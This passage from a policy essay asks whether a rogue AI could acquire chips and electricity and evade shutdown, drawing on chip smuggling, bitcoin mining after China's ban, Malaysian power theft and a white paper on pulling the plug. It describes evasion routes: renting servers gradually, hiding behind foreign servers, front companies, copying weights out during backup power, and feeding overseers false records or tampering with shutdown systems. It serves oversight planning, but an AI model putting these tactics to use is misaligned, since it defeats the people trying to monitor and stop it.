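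China's experience is weak evidence that a rogue AI could get thousands of chips in one place, because most of the Chinese companies' methods required money and legal standing, and a few large schemes accounted for most of the known smuggling. It is stronger evidence that governments couldn't stop an AI from getting a handful. Even if a rogue AI got only a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, it would have 660 H100-equivalents, enough for about 80 servers. This comparison probably exaggerates what an AI could get, since smugglers took their risks for billions of dollars, and an AI would have far less to offer them.

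### Could governments shut a rogue AI out of the chip market?

Chip controls could plausibly work against a rogue AI. A few companies control the supply of new chips, and a few large cloud providers own much of the existing stock. These companies would lose customers and face punishment if they knowingly served a rogue AI. In the Fable 5 case, a company obeyed an order the same day even though it strongly disagreed with it. China has spent heavily on getting around the controls because it sees AI as essential to its economy and its army, but few businesses or governments would make a similar effort for an AI that nobody controls.

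The opposing case is that in today's market, sellers don't need to know they are serving an AI, just as Super Micro's suppliers didn't need to know that chips were going to China. Older chips, gaming cards and powerful office computers can run smaller models, and export controls cover few of them. An AI that is good at hacking could also use other people's machines without paying, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency.

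These arguments mostly concern AIs of different sizes. A seller can justify careful checks on an order for thousands of chips, but hardly on an order for eight. The hardest cases are AIs between these sizes that grow by renting a few more servers each month, without ever placing an order that looks unusual. A provider might still notice that several new accounts were running the same software if it compared them.

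Proposals for tracking chips are meant to deal with those that companies have already sold. The simplest is a register in which owners record each advanced chip, its location and anyone they sell it to. An inspector could then compare the register with the chips in a building, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed's sites. A register would also help officials search for a rogue AI, because they would have a list of the places with enough computing power to run it and could ask the owners to look for suspicious customers.

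A more automatic method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a bad connection can also cause a delay.

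The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software for locating its chips. Installing it would be optional, so a smuggler presumably would not do so. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule does not include location checks.

Location checks would be much more useful against smuggling than against a rogue AI, because they show where a chip is but not who is using it. If the Megaspeed chips did go to China, they would have failed such a check. A chip that a rogue AI rents in Virginia would pass, because it is where its owner said it would be.

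Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working, or slow down, unless their owner regularly renews a digital licence. Governments could use this to cut off a data centre whose owner refused to disconnect an AI, without entering the building. Nvidia opposes built-in off switches, arguing that hackers could misuse them. This objection is stronger when the opponent is a rogue AI, because an AI that broke into the licensing system might renew its own licence or threaten to shut down everyone else's chips. Only chips made after the rule took effect would have the switch, so for years an AI could rent older ones.

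## Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban: moving machines and finding power

A rogue AI that had found chips would still need electricity to run them. No government has driven AI data centres out of a country, but in 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which also uses buildings full of hot machines that run day and night. The machines make trillions of guesses a second at a number puzzle, and the first miner to solve it adds the next batch of payments to bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. A guess is worth the same in Sichuan as in Texas, so miners go where electricity is cheapest.

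### Mining in China before and after the ban

In June 2021, China told its banks to stop handling cryptocurrency transactions, and one province after another closed its mines. Sichuan, where many miners used cheap hydropower, gave power companies only days to stop supplying them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, estimates each country's share of the world's mining.

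| Period | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5 percent |
| April 2021 | 46 percent |
| July and August 2021 | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3 percent |
| January 2022 | 21.1 percent |

The first two figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started* and the others from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China had lost much of its share before the crackdown, so the ban caused only part of the decline.

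The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Centre gets its location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the coins. A pool sees each member's internet address, which a miner can disguise by sending traffic through a server in another country. Germany and Ireland together account for about 5 percent of mining in the January 2022 data, although the Centre knows of no significant mining in either.

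Hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining would have been hard to find or build in a single month, so the Centre thinks that many Chinese miners never stopped. They probably hid their location behind foreign servers at first, then switched to servers inside China once they felt safe enough. Routing through another country adds delay, and a correct guess that arrives late may earn nothing. An extra fifth of a second would hardly affect an AI doing paid programming work, so it could keep hiding behind foreign servers for longer.

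Later estimates are also uncertain. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, put China's share at about 14 percent in October 2025. A recent Cambridge report puts more than 75 percent of mining in the United States, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). But the Cambridge report relies on a survey, and underground miners in China have little reason to respond.

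Even so, the amount of electricity involved is striking. The Cambridge data for September 2021 put 30.47 million trillion guesses a second in China. If each trillion guesses took 50 joules, which would have been fairly efficient at the time, the machines drew

30,470,000 × 50 ≈ 1,500,000,000 watts,

or 1.5 gigawatts. That would power about 150,000 eight-chip AI servers at 10 kilowatts each. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a great deal of computing carried on in a country whose government had banned it.

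Multiple operators hid this mining. According to the Centre, underground miners kept their sites small and scattered, and some used off-grid power. Such sites would suit an AI running separate copies of itself, but not one training a successor.

### Where the machines went

The worldwide total is more reliable than the national shares, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. It fell to a low of 57 million trillion guesses a second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December, about six months after the industry lost its largest host country, the total had recovered to 194 million trillion, almost its level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248 million trillion.

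Some of the recovery came from new machines, so six months is a poor measure of how fast the old ones moved. The first weeks provide better evidence. According to The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*, Cambridge researchers found that mining fell by 38 percent worldwide, then rose by 20 percent over July and August. They took the rise as a sign that miners had set up some Chinese machines abroad.

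The United States gained the most. Its mining capacity grew by almost two-thirds between June and August, and by January 2022 it had 38 percent of the world total. Kazakhstan, which borders China, had 18 percent in August, but miners there soon faced power cuts and then a week-long internet shutdown. The government raised taxes on mining and acted against unregistered miners, and Kazakhstan's share fell to 13 percent.

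Laos also welcomed miners at first. In 2021 it began a trial that let a few companies mine with surplus hydropower, according to DW. The Star's *Bitcoin miners pivot to South-East Asia after China crackdown* (2024) reported that the state power company stopped supplying them when a severe drought came in 2024. Both countries acted because they needed the electricity for other things, not because they had changed their minds about cryptocurrency. An AI running on a few servers would never use enough electricity to cause this problem.

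Miners moved their machines because they owned them and could use them only for mining. A miner who arrived in Texas with a container of machines needed only space and power. An AI could leave its hardware behind and copy its weights in minutes, but somebody at the destination would already need to have suitable chips, and mining chips can't run an AI model. In the earlier relocation example, the AI needed a week to find a new server.

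Mining also tolerates power cuts and slow connections well. A miner who loses power for a week loses a week's income and starts again. An AI with only one running copy could do nothing during that week, and the server's owner might inspect the machine in the meantime. Miners exchange so little data that a mobile phone connection is enough. An AI could do text-based work over a slow connection too, but copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second would take about nine days. An AI might therefore be able to hide at a remote hydropower station but have difficulty copying itself elsewhere.

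### Illegal mining in Malaysia

Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia for anyone who pays for the electricity and the taxes, but many miners don't. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), found 13,827 premises that had used power illegally to mine cryptocurrency. The energy ministry put the losses at RM4.6 billion ($1.11 billion), or about $80,000 per site, according to *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft*. The real loss is probably larger, because that figure can't include theft at sites TNB never found.

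Miners who steal electricity usually run a cable around the meter. At one site in Kuantan, the meter showed 3 amps while the machines drew 1,500, so the monthly bill was RM219 instead of RM108,000, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB loses RM3.2 million to Bitcoin miners in Kuantan* (2019).

TNB can detect this theft by comparing the power a substation sends out with the total on its customers' meters. It has begun installing meters at the local substations that supply each neighbourhood, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining*. If a substation sends out 500 kilowatts and the customers' meters add up to 400, someone is taking most of the other 100 without paying, since only a little is lost in the cables. Smart meters help narrow the search because they report each customer's use as it happens.

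Investigators then look for the building. They fly drones over rows of shops to find unexpected heat, and police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. The miners put up heat shields and cover the noise of the machines with recordings of birdsong, which neighbours have complained about.

Many sites still run for months. Police in the state of Johor arrested three men in July 2026 after about a month of mining with 71 machines at four premises, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). The Kuantan miners had lasted six months. According to Bernama, sites that police raided on 31 December 2025 had probably run for three months to a year, and police learned of them because the public had reported power disruptions. These miners were careless or unlucky enough to be caught, so the typical site may last longer.

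Raids don't always end the mining. In July 2025, officials found machines running again at premises near Alor Setar that they had already raided nine times, most recently in May, according to Berita Harian's *Sindiket bitcoin curi elektrik punca negara rugi RM4.8b*. It isn't clear how many sites reopen like this. The authorities recorded about 1,800 cases in the first half of 2025, compared with 2,399 in the previous two years combined. The deputy energy minister attributed the faster rate to bitcoin's high price, though better detection could also have contributed.

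Part of the problem is that the machines can run unattended. From 2022 to May 2026, Malaysian authorities carried out 3,049 raids, seized 75,578 machines and made 629 arrests, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). They seized about 25 machines per raid but made only about one arrest for every five raids. Bernama reported that in February 2026, officials cut off power to an empty house in the state of Melaka, where someone had hidden the cables behind curtain fabric, and arrested no one.

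The government has started pressuring landlords instead. A deputy minister warned homeowners in May 2026 that they might be responsible for what their tenants did, according to Malay Mail (2026). A landlord is easier to find than an absent miner, and whoever rented a house or a server to an AI would likewise be easier to find than the AI.

### How much electricity an AI would have to hide

A rogue AI would have little reason to steal power. Electricity is most of a bitcoin miner's running cost, so stealing it can turn a loss into a profit. An eight-chip AI server that draws 10 kilowatts uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $8,800 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $210,000 a year to rent the server. Malaysia's best method of detecting miners compares the power leaving a substation with the power recorded by customers' meters, so it would not detect an AI that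 paid for its electricity.

If the AI rented its server, nobody outside the data centre could pick out its electricity use. One server accounts for a five-thousandth of the load in a 50-megawatt data centre, and it would draw much the same power for any other busy customer. The data centre's electricity bill doesn't identify its customers.

An AI could instead pay someone to install its own machines in a house. One AI server draws somewhat more power than a home charger for an electric car, and it runs continuously. A utility with smart meters could notice such a steady load, but plenty of lawful equipment also runs all night. Several servers would be harder to hide. The theft at the Melaka house cost TNB about RM8,000 a month, or roughly 27 kilowatts at the rate implied by the Kuantan bill. That is less than three AI servers would use, but it disrupted the supply to three neighbouring homes.

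A shop or warehouse can draw more power. The 1,500 amps in Kuantan, at Malaysia's 240 volts, come to 360 kilowatts, enough for 36 servers. Malaysian raids find an average of 25 mining machines, which at about 3 kilowatts each use as much power as seven or eight servers. Groups this size have often run for months on stolen power, which suggests that an AI running a few dozen servers and paying for its electricity might last longer.

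Beyond that, a site is much harder to hide. A thousand servers need 10 megawatts before any cooling, as much as several thousand homes. A utility has to approve such a connection and often build equipment for it, so it knows about the site before the first machine arrives. Connections of this size are now valuable enough that American miners such as CleanSpark and MARA are turning their sites into AI data centres. A rogue AI that wanted its own site might lease one of these through a front company. Officials could then see the building, but they would have to work out who was really using it.

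### Who could cut the power

If officials did find the building, they might still struggle to stop the AI by switching off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that American authorities could not do this quickly within the law. They set out six steps for stopping an AI, with cutting grid power as the last resort because it is the most costly and least precise.

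| Step | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | The AI's developer, or the business using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its passwords and keys | The developer or a cloud provider | It has accounts that no one knows about |
| 3. Switch off the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
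| 4. Switch off the machines | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control |
| 5. Force others to cut the network connection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal power |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power takes over, or the AI has machines abroad |

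Malaysian officials can go straight to the last step, disconnection, because bypassing a meter is an offence under the country's electricity law. Rahmat Lim's *Federal Court rules electricity supply can only be disconnected in the presence* (2022) describes a case decided that year in which the utility, TNB, replaced a customer's tampered meter, kept supplying the customer and then tried to disconnect the premises a few weeks later. Malaysia's top court held that TNB could cut the supply only while an offence was continuing. A data centre that hosts a rogue AI and pays for its power may not be committing any offence against the utility.

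American law has a similar gap. Power grid rules don't provide for quickly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). Officials could probably get a court order eventually, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Colgan and his co-authors think the courts are still the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily.

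Colgan and colleagues accept that if an AI threatened civilisation as a whole, someone would cut the power and deal with the legal questions afterwards. They are more worried about a moderately dangerous AI on machines that officials can identify. In their example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments labelled as consulting fees. It also sends the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't switch off the adapted agent because the developer doesn't control it or its hardware.

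In that example, the data centre's staff could still unplug the right machines, and most operators would presumably do so once they believed the evidence. The grid matters only if several earlier steps have failed. Those steps seem unlikely to all fail independently, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI might cause every failure deliberately, by deceiving the people in charge or tampering with the shutdown systems.

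One criticism of current policy proposals is that they mostly settle who should decide to stop an AI and leave out how to do it. DW reported that Congressman Ted Lieu, for instance, wants AI companies to be able to disable or slow the processes that a rogue model depends on. Companies are already working on this. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began building shutdown procedures meant to run without waiting for a person, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such measures could work very quickly on a company's own computers, but they can't reach a copy on somebody else's.

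### Backup power, and an AI that moves first

Data centres are built to survive a power cut. Batteries take over at once until diesel generators start, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or more. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases of data centres running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Some new AI data centres also generate their own electricity from gas and may hardly need the grid.

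Backup power would mostly delay a shutdown rather than prevent it, because police could stop the fuel trucks or enter the building. But in one day on diesel, a data centre with a working network could send out more than a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model, at 13 minutes per copy. It would therefore make sense to cut the network before the power. Cutting the network from outside is difficult because a large data centre may have connections from many carriers, and a single open connection would be enough to send copies out.

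A footnote in the white paper limits its whole argument to AIs that could not quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an AI can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They say some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. That may be true of agents that call a company's model, but few devices could run a large model locally.

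The larger an AI with its own model had become, the more damage a power cut would do, because a thousand servers are much harder to replace than one. Although the Chinese miners had some warning and could take their machines with them, world mining still took about six months to recover.
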